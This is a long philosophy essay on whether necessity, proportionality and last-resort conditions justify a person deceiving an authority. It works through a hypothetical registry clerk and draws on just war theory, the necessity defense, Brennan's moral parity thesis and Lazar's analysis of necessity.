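# Necessity, Proportionality and Last Resort as Conditions on Deceiving Authority

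## What are these conditions, and where do they come from?

People who work under an authority sometimes believe that it is about to do serious wrong, and some decide to deceive it. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out conditions for other drastic ways of preventing a wrong, such as going to war, killing an attacker or breaking the law. The threat must be imminent, and the act must be necessary, be a last resort, have a reasonable chance of success, and do harm only in proportion to the harm it prevents. Not every theory includes all five conditions, and the people who framed them mostly had violence or lawbreaking in mind. How far they also apply to deception is a separate question.

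In a hypothetical case, a clerk in a population registry receives an order from her superior to list certain residents. She believes that the police will use the list to detain them unlawfully. She can complain to an inspector who oversees the registry, refuse the order openly, falsely report that the records are lost, or destroy the registry, which many other people depend on to prove who they are.

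### Deception, lies and authority

Only one of these four courses, the false report, is plainly a deception. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief, by lying or by other means. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends others to believe. This is close to the standard philosophical definition, although Fallis notes in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that several philosophers now deny that a liar must intend to deceive anyone. The dispute matters little in the clerk's case, because her report is useless unless her superior believes it.

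A person can lie without deceiving anyone, because deceiving, unlike lying, requires success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) cites a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his Fascist guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is somewhere else, but the comrade really is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta has lied, but he has deceived nobody about where the comrade was. Similarly, a clerk whose superior sees through her false story has lied without deceiving him.

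Deception doesn't require a lie. The clerk could lead her superior to believe, falsely, that the records are gone by moving the files to the wrong shelf so that a search finds nothing. She could also truthfully remark that the basement flooded last winter and let him draw the same false conclusion, which philosophers call paltering.

Silence is harder to classify. If the clerk never mentions that a second archive exists, her superior may remain ignorant of it without believing anything false. Some philosophers count keeping a person ignorant as deception, but the term is used here in the narrower sense, which requires a false belief. Even so, silence can mislead when people take it for an answer. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror was guilty of perjury because he stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions, which counted as a negative answer.

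Open refusal creates no false belief. The superior knows that the clerk has the records and will not use them, and he can argue with her, discipline her or give the job to someone else. Destroying the registry is sabotage, and it is also deception only if she disguises it, for instance by blaming a fire.

An authority is a person or body with a recognized claim to direct others, such as an official, a court, a legislature or an employer. A recognized claim can still be unsound. Jason Brennan and Cécile Fabre have written about whether holding office gives anyone extra protection against deception.

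### Just war theory

Last resort, proportionality and hope of success are familiar from just war theory, the traditional account of when states may go to war and how they may fight. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* sets them out as limits on a war that already has a just cause, such as resisting aggression. The war must have a reasonable hope of achieving its aims, since otherwise its destruction serves no purpose. The destruction must not be excessive relative to the benefits. The war is also wrong if less destructive means, such as diplomacy, could have secured the same benefits.

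Hurka then shortens the list. He argues that hope of success is not a separate condition, because a war with almost no chance of achieving anything has almost no expected benefit to weigh against its destruction, and so is already disproportionate. Last resort is the necessity condition applied to the choice of whether to fight at all. For a war w, let the net effect N(w) be the relevant benefits B(w) minus the relevant harms H(w). The war is proportionate only if N(w) is sufficiently positive. It is a last resort only if N(w) is also better than N(a) for every alternative a.

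Proportionality compares a war's effects with what would have happened without it. If removing a dictator kills 10,000 civilians and he would have killed 100,000, the war counts as saving 90,000 lives. A slight net benefit is not enough, however. Hurka gives more weight to the harms a war directly causes than to its benefits, and he excludes some benefits altogether, so ending a recession cannot make a disproportionate war proportionate.

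An act can be proportionate but unnecessary. Suppose the unlawful detentions would be bad enough to outweigh the loss of the whole registry. Destroying the registry would then be proportionate, but it would be unnecessary if a false report would have kept the list from the police equally well.

Hurka's version of last resort depends on whether diplomacy would have turned out better, allowing for the risk that failed talks give the aggressor time to rearm. It does not require a state to have tried diplomacy. But "last resort" ordinarily suggests that other options were tried first, so it helps to distinguish it from necessity. The necessity condition requires that no less harmful option would avert the threat well enough, a comparison that Seth Lazar has analysed in detail. Last resort requires that the agent first try the acceptable alternatives, above all legitimate channels, or reasonably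 judge them useless. Suppose the inspector is secretly in league with the superior, and the clerk, who does not suspect this, lies without first approaching the inspector. Her lie was in fact necessary, because no milder option would have worked, but it was not a last resort, because she neither tried the channel nor had grounds for dismissing it.

### The necessity defense

Criminal lawyers reached similar requirements through cases. In 1884 a passing ship rescued three English sailors who had stayed alive in a lifeboat by killing and eating a companion. The Crown charged two of them with murder. The resulting case, *Regina v Dudley & Stephens*, is a classic text on the necessity defense, as Schwartz (2008) recounts in *Is There a Common Law Necessity Defense in Federal Criminal Law?* The court held, however, that the sailors' plight did not count as necessity in law.

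The necessity defense, also called choice of evils, is a plea that breaking the law was the only way to avoid a greater harm. Its wording varies among American jurisdictions. In the Ninth Circuit, one of the federal appeals regions, defendants must offer evidence that they faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected their conduct to avert that harm directly, and had no legal alternative. Schwartz calls this formulation typical of federal law, although when he wrote, the Supreme Court had avoided deciding whether federal defendants can rely on the defense at all. If the clerk's false report were itself a crime, a court applying these elements would ask when the police meant to act, whether they had another copy of the records, and why she had not gone to the inspector.

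The Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation, has a looser test. Its section on choice of evils mentions neither imminence nor a direct causal link. The defendant must believe the conduct is necessary to avoid some harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. The defense is also unavailable if the legislature has already decided the conflict of values, a rule known as legislative preclusion.

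Courts developed the necessity defense because legislatures cannot foresee every emergency. A judge who accepts the plea makes the exception that the lawmaker would presumably have made. Schwartz gives the example of a hiker caught in a snowstorm who breaks into a cabin. The hiker cannot bargain with the owner, and the law approves the outcome they would have agreed on. This reasoning fits the clerk less well, because she can ask her superior for permission to withhold the records and knows he will refuse. Any justification for lying to him would therefore have to rest on something other than his presumed consent.

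### Theories of resistance

Political philosophers have instead asked when citizens of a democracy may break its laws in protest. The most influential answer is Rawls's, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his book *A Theory of Justice*. He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy, and he places three conditions on it. The injustice must be substantial and clear, preferably a serious violation of equal liberty or a blatant denial of fair opportunity. The dissenters must already have made the normal appeals to the majority in good faith and failed. If several minorities have equally strong claims, they should coordinate, since too much disobedience at once could damage a largely just constitution.

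The requirement of failed appeals is a last-resort condition, but a fairly relaxed one. Rawls does not demand that dissenters exhaust every legal means, because one can always make another speech. Past efforts need only have shown that the majority is immovable. He drops the requirement in extreme cases, such as when a legislature bans the religion of a defenseless minority. He does not make success a condition. He treats whether disobedience will achieve anything or merely provoke retaliation as a question of prudence that arises once the right to disobey is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* reports a stricter view, on which only a high probability of positive change can justify exposing society to the risk of disorder.

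The clerk's lie falls outside this theory because Rawls defines civil disobedience as "not covert or secretive". If she refused openly, he would call it conscientious refusal, which means not complying with a direct order in a way the authorities can see. The last-resort condition often does not apply to such refusal. A soldier, for example, need not carry out an inherently evil command while he waits for an appeal to higher authority. Rawls calls hidden noncompliance "conscientious evasion" and gives the secret breaking of a fugitive slave law as an example, but he sets no separate conditions for it.

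He also confines the theory to societies that are nearly just. He thinks resistance to a thoroughly unjust system can surely be justified in some circumstances, but he does not discuss when. Other writers return to just war theory for those cases and require violent revolutionaries to satisfy proportionality, last resort and a reasonable chance of success.

Some later work deals with covert resistance directly. Edyvane and Kulenovic's *Disruptive Disobedience* proposes a new category for anonymous and covert disruption, such as politically motivated hacking. Such disruption fits badly with a theory that bases the legitimacy of dissent on publicity and willingness to accept punishment. Lai's *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* argues that anyone who accepts that civil disobedience is sometimes justified should accept the same of uncivil disobedience, a label that other writers apply to covert,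 evasive, violent or offensive acts. Some theorists instead stretch the idea of publicity, so that Edward Snowden, who secretly copied and leaked documents about American surveillance programs, still counts as civilly disobedient because he later claimed responsibility. The clerk could likewise admit her lie once the danger had passed, but she would still have misled her superior until then.

### Justification, excuse and liability

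These conditions all bear on whether an act is justified, which lawyers distinguish from whether it is excused. A justified act was permissible, whereas an excused act was wrong but the agent is not fully to blame for it. Schwartz treats necessity as a justification, because the hiker in the snowstorm rationally chose the lesser evil, but treats duress as an excuse. If a gunman forces the clerk to add an innocent neighbor's name to the list, and a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted the threat, the clerk has an excuse even if adding the name was not the lesser evil. Courts usually acquit in both kinds of case, and some blur the difference, but it still matters because only a justified act is one that later clerks may take as a model.

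A further distinction concerns the person harmed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates it with two cases. In the first, a man tries to kill another out of jealousy, and the victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade at the attacker. The attacker is liable to this harm, meaning that he has no right against it in the circumstances. He has no grounds for complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back.

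In the second case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. If the bystander may divert the trolley anyway, she has a lesser-evil justification, meaning that she may infringe his right because doing so prevents much greater harm. Since he still holds that right, a small net gain would not justify infringing it, and many people think the victim of such a choice has a claim to compensation.

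If the superior knows that the detentions are unlawful, the clerk can argue that he is liable to be deceived about the records, so her lie infringes none of his rights. The argument is weaker if someone has misled him about the purpose of the list, because philosophers disagree about whether a blameless person who threatens others is liable to anything. The lie may also affect people who had no part in the order, such as an archivist who takes the blame for losing the files, and the clerk can defend that effect only as the lesser evil.

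### From killing and lawbreaking to deception

Just war theorists wrote their conditions for killing, and lawyers and theorists of disobedience wrote theirs for breaking the law. A lie to an authority can involve neither. The clerk's false report physically injures no one, and a similar lie to a private employer might not break any law. The conditions on killing are strict partly because the right not to be killed is so strong. If the right not to be deceived is weaker, or if the superior has lost it, some of those conditions may be less strict for lies or not apply at all. But like the soldier and the protester, the clerk sets aside an ordinary moral rule, on her own judgment, to prevent a harm. A lie that achieves nothing, or that does more damage than it prevents, is hard to defend in any setting. So the case for applying necessity and proportionality to lies looks fairly good, while imminence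 and last resort need more argument.

Secrecy also makes it harder to apply these conditions to deception. War has its ruses, but a country under attack generally knows it is at war. A defendant who pleads necessity does so in a courtroom, where other people can test her account, and Rawls's protester acts in public and gives fair notice. A successful deception gives nobody the chance to test the deceiver's reasons. Suppose the clerk has misread the order, and the list is for evacuating a flood zone. If she refuses openly, her superior can show her the evacuation plan. But if she tells him the records are lost, he believes her and leaves without mentioning the flood, so her mistake goes uncorrected.

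## Does it matter that the person deceived holds authority?

The man the clerk thinks of deceiving is a state official who is entitled to give her orders. Brennan (2019) argues in *When All Else Fails* that lying to him needs no more justification than lying to a private person who planned the same wrong, though many people would say it needs more.

### Moral parity and special immunity

Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, calls the common view the special immunity thesis. It holds that the conditions for deceiving, sabotaging or attacking a government agent in defense of oneself or others are much stricter than those for doing the same to a civilian. Brennan's own view, the moral parity thesis, is that the conditions are the same.

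Neither thesis specifies the conditions, but Brennan sketches some for lying. On his account, lying is presumptively wrong, but a person who does or plans something deeply unjust can become liable to deception. Even then, perhaps one may not lie to that person if an honest alternative would work equally well. A reader could reject these conditions and still accept parity.

Parity applies only to what Brennan calls defensive action, which aims to stop a particular injustice. He does not claim that people may use lies or violence to punish officials or to change the law. The clerk's false report is defensive because she wants to keep certain residents out of detention, not to reform the police. Both theses also concern only government agents, so a believer in special immunity could accept that an employee may lie to a private company under the ordinary conditions.

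Brennan argues from pairs of cases. In one pair, Ann runs a small business and hides part of her income, in one case from a mafia that charges protection money according to her profits, and in the other from the tax authorities. In another example, Bob announces that he will fine anyone who buys Chinese supplies, and Ann, who owns a factory, tricks him into thinking she has complied. Brennan judges businesses that lie about complying with unfair regulations in the same way. Anyone who accepts lying to the private wrongdoer must also accept lying to the official, or find a morally relevant difference between the two.

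The clerk's case has a private counterpart. Suppose a gang leader asks a hotel receptionist for the guest list so that his men can kidnap some of the guests. Most people would let her lie and say that the list is lost. Gary Chartier, in a review for the Independent Institute, points out that followers of Augustine and Kant would not allow this, because they think lying is always wrong, but they would condemn both lies equally and so give officials no special protection.

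Sepe, in a review of *When All Else Fails*, worries that this method may miss what matters about institutions because it relies on intuitions about individuals outside any institutional setting. In the tax case, for example, the mafia has no claim to Ann's money, but the state may have one, and defenders and critics of taxation disagree about whether it does. Comparing the two cases shows only that Ann may treat the tax as extortion if it is as unjust as extortion.

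A sympathetic anarchist's review of *When All Else Fails* in *The Philosophers' Magazine* raises a different problem, that Brennan's parity thesis may be close to a disguised tautology. Suppose a defender of special immunity says that some feature, F, protects officials. Brennan imagines a private person with F. If F does not protect that person, it looks irrelevant. If it does, then private people with F have the same protection, and parity still holds. If the reviewer is right, accepting the thesis tells the clerk rather little, because she still has to ask whether her superior has any feature that would protect a private person in his place.

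### The duty to obey

One argument for special immunity starts from political authority, the supposed power of governments to create duties by issuing commands. In *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, an essay for the magazine Reason, Brennan imagines walking around Washington and commanding people not to kill. They would have a duty not to kill, but not because he said so, whereas a government with authority can create a duty just by commanding something. If citizens owe officials obedience, it seems wrong to trick officials out of it.

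Brennan replies that philosophers have never shown that governments have this power. Social contract theory relies on an agreement that citizens never made and cannot leave. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls appealed instead to fair play, the idea that people who benefit from public goods should do their share in providing them. Brennan grants that fair play may explain why people should pay taxes and serve on juries, but not why they should let a police officer return an escaped slave to his owner. Even a government with authority over other matters would need a specific authority to commit severe injustice, and he has found no convincing argument that any government has it.

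Sepe thinks Brennan dismisses legitimacy too quickly and ignores its best modern defenses. Joseph Raz, for example, argues that someone has authority over you if you would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. Sepe adds that if everyone acted on their own idea of justice, they would fail to coordinate, perhaps disastrously.

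Under Raz's test, the superior probably has authority over much of the clerk's work, because the clerk is likely to release the right records more often by following instructions than by deciding each request herself. But she does not act better by following an order that leads to unlawful detention. Sepe also makes an exception for egregious injustice and agrees with Brennan about brutal dictatorships. The two disagree mainly about lesser wrongs in democracies, such as an unfair regulation.

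The duty to obey is an odd basis for protecting authorities against deception, because the clerk would breach that duty just as much by refusing openly.

A subordinate has a closer tie to her superior than an ordinary citizen has, since she took a job that involves following his instructions. Brennan denies that this gives superiors even a limited immunity. If he promised to obey a colleague in exchange for a salary, he says, it would still be wrong for him to hack the neighbors' emails on command, because his promise does not cancel other people's rights. He concludes that police officers should refuse to enforce unjust laws or, better yet, pretend to agree and then not enforce them.

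The example shows that the clerk need not hand over the list, but not that she may lie about it. To justify the lie, Brennan needs the further premise that openly refusing would protect the residents less well.

### Good faith and better knowledge

Officials who do wrong often mean well. Brennan compares a terrorist leader who manipulates the American military into an unjust invasion with a president who orders one because he sincerely believes it serves the nation. Perhaps the president's good faith makes it harder to justify acting against him.

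Brennan answers that this would protect only those officials who act in good faith, and that private wrongdoers can have good intentions too. He imagines a health guru who sincerely believes that caffeine is dangerous and locks coffee drinkers in his basement for their own good. Brennan finds it plausible that a defender must give some weight to the life of an innocent aggressor, but he thinks the weight is the same whether or not the aggressor holds office. If officials act in good faith more often than other wrongdoers, the same rule will more often require a stronger justification for deceiving them.

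In *Is Belief In the Moral Parity Thesis Dangerous?*, Brennan treats officials' better knowledge as a matter of evidence. He considers a bystander who sees a police officer apparently about to execute someone. Brennan thinks she should presume that the officer has a good reason, at least until she knows more, because a police officer who uses force is more likely to be justified than a random person who does.

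Sepe asks why the officer's better knowledge isn't enough to justify special immunity from deception. That knowledge gives the clerk a reason to presume that the order is proper. If she obtains the police plan and reads that the detentions have no legal basis, she no longer has that reason, but an immunity would still protect her superior.

Sepe also argues that deference to officials prevents conflict between onlookers. If one bystander attacks an officer to protect the man being restrained, another may attack the first bystander to protect the officer. A lie is less likely to start a fight, but it can cause similar confusion. For example, a colleague who does not know why the registry's records have vanished may restore them from a backup.

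### Democratic legitimacy

Officials in a democracy can also claim to be carrying out decisions in which everyone had a say. One version of this argument is that the majority is more likely to be right than any single dissenter. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Brennan replies that voters are too ignorant and biased to judge justice reliably.

That reply does not answer a version that Sepe takes from Thomas Christiano, in which democratic decisions have authority because the process treats all members of society with equal respect, as it can even if many voters are badly informed. Someone who secretly frustrates the result gives her own judgment more weight than everyone else's. Brennan answers this version better when he complains that, on the common view, his neighbors could abolish his right of self-defense by electing someone to office. Equal respect for voters does not obviously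 entitle them to authorize serious wrongs against a minority.

Christiano's argument also applies more to some officials than others. The detentions in the clerk's case are unlawful, so her lie would not block any democratic decision. If a fairly elected legislature had authorized them after open debate, she would be overriding its judgment as well as her superior's, and she would need to show that the detentions violated rights that no majority may take away.

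Sepe has a separate objection to Brennan's view that politicians may lie to voters, and judges may lie about what the law means, to prevent injustice. Sepe compares such lying to what game theorists call cheap talk, in which a sender gives information to a receiver whose interests differ from hers. A receiver who expects the sender to say whatever suits her purposes has no reason to believe her, so her messages end up carrying no information. Citizens already distrust politicians, but they regard those who lie as bad people. Sepe fears that if citizens came to regard the liars as good people, they would stop believing politicians altogether. Opportunists could also pose as people of conscience.

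The danger to trust is a serious objection to a broad permission to lie, but a weaker one to a narrow permission. A superior whose clerks lie only to prevent grave wrongs can still believe almost everything they report. Any institution that depends on honest reports, including hospitals and banks as well as governments, would suffer if its employees lied freely.

A deceiver's own office can also give her reasons not to lie. Sepe argues that the rule of law requires judges to state their true views of what the law is. In his Independent Institute review, Chartier accepts moral parity but doubts that judges will often need to lie. He argues that clear constitutional provisions leave no room for lying, and that judges can honestly interpret vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment" in moral terms.

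### Becoming liable to deception

Even if the superior's office does not protect him, the clerk still has to ask whether the superior has a right not to be deceived in these circumstances. In *The Ethics of Undercover Policing*, Nathan examines how people can lose that right. An undercover officer who joins a criminal gang might deceive its members for months. Nathan argues that the members' own conduct makes them liable to deception and manipulation as a means of preventing their crimes. He rejects the dirty-hands view, on which the officer wrongs them for the sake of a necessary good, and he also denies that good consequences always justify such operations.

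Suppose the officer also befriends the gang leader's mother, who thinks her son runs an honest business. She has done nothing to make herself liable, so the officer can justify deceiving her only as the lesser evil, and he may do much less to her than to her son.

Nathan writes about officials who deceive private people, which is the reverse of the clerk's situation. But if people become liable by threatening others with wrongful harm, officials can too.

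One critic objects that this basis is too narrow. The designer of a tax-evasion scheme seems a fair target for an undercover officer, even if the lost revenue is spread so thinly that nobody is noticeably worse off. The police also want to bring criminals to trial, so they may continue a deception after they could have ended the threat. But if the clerk's superior abandons the list when he hears that the records are lost, his threat no longer justifies her in deceiving him for another six months to gather evidence against him.

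Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, defends a similar view of spying. She regards deception as presumptively wrong but permits it to thwart violations of fundamental rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources needed for a flourishing life. The deception must also be necessary, proportionate and effective.

In her main example, a state called Green faces conquest by a quasi-state organization called Blue. A Green agent befriends Blue's guerrilla fighters under a false identity and passes on what he learns about a planned attack. The fighters have forfeited their right not to be deceived, so the agent does not wrong them.

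Fabre's view is narrower than Brennan's in one respect. Unlawful detention violates a fundamental right, so both could allow the clerk to lie to a superior who knowingly takes part in it. A business that lies about complying with an annoying but harmless regulation would have more trouble meeting Fabre's standard, although Brennan might approve.

Fabre also considers innocent people close to the target. In a second version of the example, the agent joins the household of a Blue commander and has to deceive the commander's relatives. Fabre originally argued that the agent may deceive them only as a side effect of deceiving the commander. Lars Christie objected that the relatives might endanger the agent if they discovered his identity, and Fabre now agrees that the agent may deceive them deliberately, before any such danger arises. She still thinks deceiving innocent people on purpose is generally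 harder to justify than deceiving them as a side effect.

### The official who does not know

These accounts imply two standards for deceiving an official, which correspond to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls narrow and wide proportionality in the ethics of self-defense. A liable person has lost his right only against a certain amount of harm, and narrow proportionality limits the defender to that amount. Wide proportionality is stricter and applies when harm is justified as the lesser evil, which requires the good to outweigh the harm by a large margin.

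A superior who knows that the detentions are unlawful falls under the narrow standard, so the clerk's lie to him need only be necessary and narrowly proportionate. She may tell him that the records are lost, but if that lie would work, she may not instead get him out of the building by telling him that his daughter has died. Even if the milder lie would fail, a lie that cruel might be more than he is liable to when the threatened wrong is small.

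The right standard is harder to identify when the superior does not know the true purpose of the order. He may think the list is for a flood evacuation, or that the residents are criminals whom the police can lawfully arrest. The main accounts of liability treat these mistakes differently. The following table assumes that each belief is reasonable but false, and that handing over the list counts as part of the threat to the residents.

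| What makes a person liable | He expects an evacuation | He expects lawful arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for the threat | Not liable | Not liable |
| Causing the threat | Liable | Liable |
| Being morally responsible for the threat | Not liable, unless he has reason to suspect misuse | Probably liable |
| Treating people as if they lacked a right that they have | Not liable | Liable |

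Jeff McMahan, who defends the responsibility account, contrasts two people. A driver loses control of her car through no fault of her own and is about to kill a pedestrian. A man makes a call without knowing that a terrorist has rigged his phone to set off a bomb. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive harm because she knew that driving carries some risk, but the caller is not, because he had no reason to suspect that he was endangering anyone. An official who expects an evacuation resembles the caller if the police have never misused the registry, and the driver if they have. Critics doubt that such small differences in foreseeability can matter so much.

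Jonathan Quong defends the account in the last row. An official who expects arrests wrongly treats the residents as if they had no right against detention. An official who expects an evacuation makes no such mistake, so he keeps his own rights even though his list does just as much damage.

The strongest reason to doubt that either official is liable is that he has evidence that he is doing his duty. It seems fair for people to bear the consequences of risks they choose to take, but an official under orders may not think he has a choice. But philosophers have tested these accounts mostly on cases of killing. An official who is slightly responsible for a threat may keep his right to life and still lose his right to an honest answer about some records. Some theorists go further and count a person as liable to any burden he has a duty to bear, even if he has done nothing wrong. On that view,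 a wholly innocent official might be liable to a small deception, because he ought to accept a minor burden to avoid helping to detain innocent people.

If the official is not liable, the clerk needs a lesser-evil justification, which she may easily have. Suppose the police plan to hold forty residents for months, and the lie makes her superior search for a day. The harm to the residents is so much greater than the harm to him that she may lie whether or not he knows what the list is for.

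The superior's innocence matters more when the threatened wrong is smaller or the lie harms him more. Suppose the police only want to collect an unlawful fine of $20 from each of five residents, and the false report will put a reprimand on the superior's record. If he is part of the scheme, he is plausibly liable to bear the reprimand. If he doesn't know about the scheme, the lie would damage an innocent man's career to save other people $100, and the clerk could not justify it as the lesser evil.

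An innocent superior may also have reason to welcome the deception. Fabre suggests that the agent in the commander's house may deceive the relatives partly for their own sake, since he spares them the commander's revenge and keeps them from taking part in a wrong. The clerk could offer a similar justification for deceiving a superior who would be horrified to learn what the police intend. But she could instead tell him what they intend, and he might refuse the order himself. The lie is necessary only if she has good reason to think that he would not believe her, would alert the police, or would be unable to stop them.

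## Is a lie the least harmful way to resist?

Complaining to the inspector and refusing openly are both milder than falsely reporting that the records are lost. If either would protect the residents just as well, the clerk has no need to lie. But the milder course is often less likely to work, and then she has to decide how much extra risk to the residents she should accept to avoid deceiving anyone.

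### Lazar's analysis of necessity

Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) considers this kind of choice for someone under attack. Lazar starts from the simple rule that harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less harm on the attacker. A man who can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg.

The rule ignores everyone except the attacker. Suppose the man can stop her by shooting her in the arm or the leg, and either injury would be equally bad for her, but the shot at her leg might also hit a bystander. That shot is unnecessary, even though it does the attacker no extra harm. The bystander's injuries must therefore count, and count for more than the attacker's, because the bystander has nothing to do with the threat. Lazar calls the result morally weighted harm. In the clerk's case, a day of pointless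 searching counts for less if the superior knows that the detentions are unlawful than if he is innocent, and any trouble for the archivist counts in full.

Lazar also limits the comparison to what a reasonable person could judge from the defender's evidence. Almost every attacker could be stopped by some perfectly placed shot that would not kill her, so if all the facts counted, killing would almost never be necessary. If a hidden button would raise a barrier but the defender cannot know about it, he can shoot and still satisfy the necessity condition, because it requires him to minimize the risk of harm as far as he can tell.

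The hardest problem is that options differ in their chances of success. Suppose the defender has a 0.5 chance of surviving if he disarms the attacker, which would break her rib, and a 0.9 chance if he shoots her dead. Both could avert the threat, so under the simple rule he must disarm her. He would have to do so even if disarming her had a 0.1 chance of working, so the rule gives his own life almost no weight.

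One repair is to let the defender choose the most effective proportionate option and to rule out only those that do more harm for the same or a lower chance of success. But if disarming the attacker would break her rib and had a 0.85 chance of working, this rule would let him kill her instead for an extra 0.05 chance of success. Requiring only a "similar" chance of success doesn't help much, because the same kind of counterexample arises wherever the cutoff for "similar" is set.

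Lazar therefore drops thresholds and compares the options in pairs. A defender's option is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful alternative, the extra harm it would avert justifies the extra harm it would risk inflicting. Lazar illustrates this with pairs of numbers, giving the weighted harm inflicted first and the weighted harm averted second.

| Scenario | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
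| A | [10, 10] | [11, 10] |
| B | [10, 10] | [15, 14] |

In scenario A, option 2 inflicts one more unit of harm than option 1 but averts no more, so the extra unit serves no purpose. In scenario B, option 2 averts four more units than option 1 but inflicts five more. One unit is again superfluous, so option 2 is unnecessary.

If I is the harm inflicted and A is the harm averted, a more harmful option m meets the condition against a milder option n only if I(m) − I(n) ≤ A(m) − A(n). In other words, m's net effect must be at least as good as n's. Hurka's version is stricter because it requires an option to have a better net effect than every alternative, including the more harmful ones.

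### The clerk's four options

The numbers in this version of the clerk's case are invented. Suppose the detentions would cause 20 units of harm, and her chance of preventing them is 15% if she complains, 25% if she refuses, 60% if she lies and 70% if she destroys the registry. Multiplying each chance by 20 gives the expected harm averted.

| Option | [inflicted, averted] | Compared with the next milder option | Necessary? |
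|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | [1, 3] | Inflicts 1 more than compliance, averts 3 more | Yes |
| Refusal | [2, 5] | Inflicts 1 more than complaint, averts 2 more | Yes |
| Lie | [6, 12] | Inflicts 4 more than refusal, averts 7 more | Yes |
| Destruction | [15, 14] | Inflicts 9 more than the lie, averts 2 more | No |

The lie also passes when compared with complaint, since it inflicts 5 more units of harm and averts 9 more. Destroying the registry fails against every alternative, including compliance, because it does more harm than it prevents. If it inflicted only 13 units, it would be proportionate but would still fail, because it would inflict 7 more units than the lie to avert 2 more.

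Three of the four options satisfy Lazar's condition, though they can't all be necessary in the everyday sense. Lazar accepts this result. His condition excludes superfluous harm and lets the defender choose among the remaining options, so the clerk may lie or do something milder and less effective. Only the lie would satisfy Hurka's version, because it has the best net effect.

The table counts compliance as [0, 0], as if the clerk would be doing nothing. This makes compliance look better than it is, because by handing over the list she would be helping the police to detain people unlawfully. A subordinate who has been given an order cannot stay out of a wrong by doing nothing, as a bystander usually can.

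The test of proportionality also compares an option with doing no harm, so any option that passes Lazar's test is normally proportionate too. The exception is when every available option is disproportionate. Lazar imagines an attacker who is about to break the wrist of a defender standing on a pressure pad. If the defender stays on the pad, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he steps off, a different dart will put her in the hospital for a year. Stepping off is necessary because the only alternative is worse, but a year in the hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar thinks the defender should step off as the lesser evil, but that doing so would not be justified self-defense.

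Small changes to the case can alter the clerk's result. Suppose the superior blames the archivist for the missing records and fires him, which raises the harm of the lie from 6 to 10. The lie is still proportionate, because it averts 12. But it now causes 8 more units of harm than refusal would and averts only 7 more, so it is unnecessary. The archivist could complain that the clerk should have refused, even though her lie did more good than harm.

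The clerk's own losses also count, because Lazar subtracts any incidental harm to the defender from the harm averted. If refusing would bring the clerk a punishment worth one unit, refusal becomes [2, 4], and the lie that loses the archivist his job just passes, at 8 against 8. An authority that punishes refusal harshly therefore makes it easier for its subordinates to justify lying.

Doubt about the threat has the opposite effect, because it makes averting the threat less important and gives more weight to the harm inflicted. Lazar notes that a soldier usually knows much less than a person under attack about whether the threat is real and unjustified. The clerk is more like the soldier, since she has seen only one order and perhaps part of a police plan. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the detentions are unlawful, the harm she can expect to avert falls by at least half, which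 makes refusal [2, 2.5] and the lie [6, 6]. The lie then inflicts 4 more units of harm than refusal and averts only 3.5 more, so she should not tell it, even if she gives no extra weight to the harm it does her superior.

### How much does a lie weigh?

All these results depend on the 6 units assigned to the lie. Some of that harm is easy to identify, such as the wasted search, the archivist's trouble and any loss of trust in the registry. Whether being deceived is a further harm depends on why lying is wrong. *On the Wrongness of Lies* (Sunstein, 2021) contrasts a utilitarian answer, which points to consequences such as the loss of trust, with a Kantian answer, which treats a lie as "a close cousin to coercion". On the Kantian answer, the lie wrongs the superior even if it has no bad consequences for him.

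Many people think deception is milder than force. MacIntyre (1994) observes that many societies permit certain protective lies, such as those told to defend one's household, and that some require them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reasoned that if we may kill in self-defense, it would be strange if we were not allowed to lie when lying would defend us better.

Sissela Bok makes a similar argument in her book *Lying*. She describes deceit and violence as the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings. Both can make people act against their will, and deceit can do most of the harm that violence does. Since people may use violence to defend themselves or to protect someone from a murderer, she concludes that they may also use deceit for these purposes, perhaps more readily.

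Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, argues against two assumptions behind this way of thinking. The Moral Asymmetry Thesis holds that coercion is morally worse than deception, and the Moral Entailment Thesis holds that deception is permissible in any situation where coercion is. Both theses apply when all else is equal, meaning that coercion and deception would leave the victim equally badly off, counting financial, physical and psychological harm.

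Mahon begins by denying that deception is a kind of coercion. The distinction matters because, if deception were a mild form of coercion, permission to use a harsher form would plausibly cover it. Coercion either overpowers people, as when kidnappers carry someone off, or makes their options more or less appealing, as when a robber threatens to shoot. Deception leads people to act on a false belief about what they are doing. Mahon traces the difference to Aristotle, who distinguished acts done under force from acts done in ignorance.

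Mahon's argument against the asymmetry thesis starts from Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Mahon takes this to rule out treating people in ways to which they cannot possibly agree. The victim of a deception cannot agree to it, because if he knew about it he would not be deceived. Coercion seems to fail the same test, since a threat undermines any agreement it produces, so the two might appear equally bad.

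Mahon distinguishes coercion from deception by what the victim knows. A bank teller held at gunpoint knows that she is carrying out the robber's will, and she may resist if she gets the chance. Someone who gives a con artist money for a new church roof does not think of resisting, because he thinks he is helping the church. A kidnapped person may be as helpless as the donor, but she does not mistakenly cooperate with her kidnappers. Mahon concludes that deception uses people more completely than coercion does and is therefore worse.

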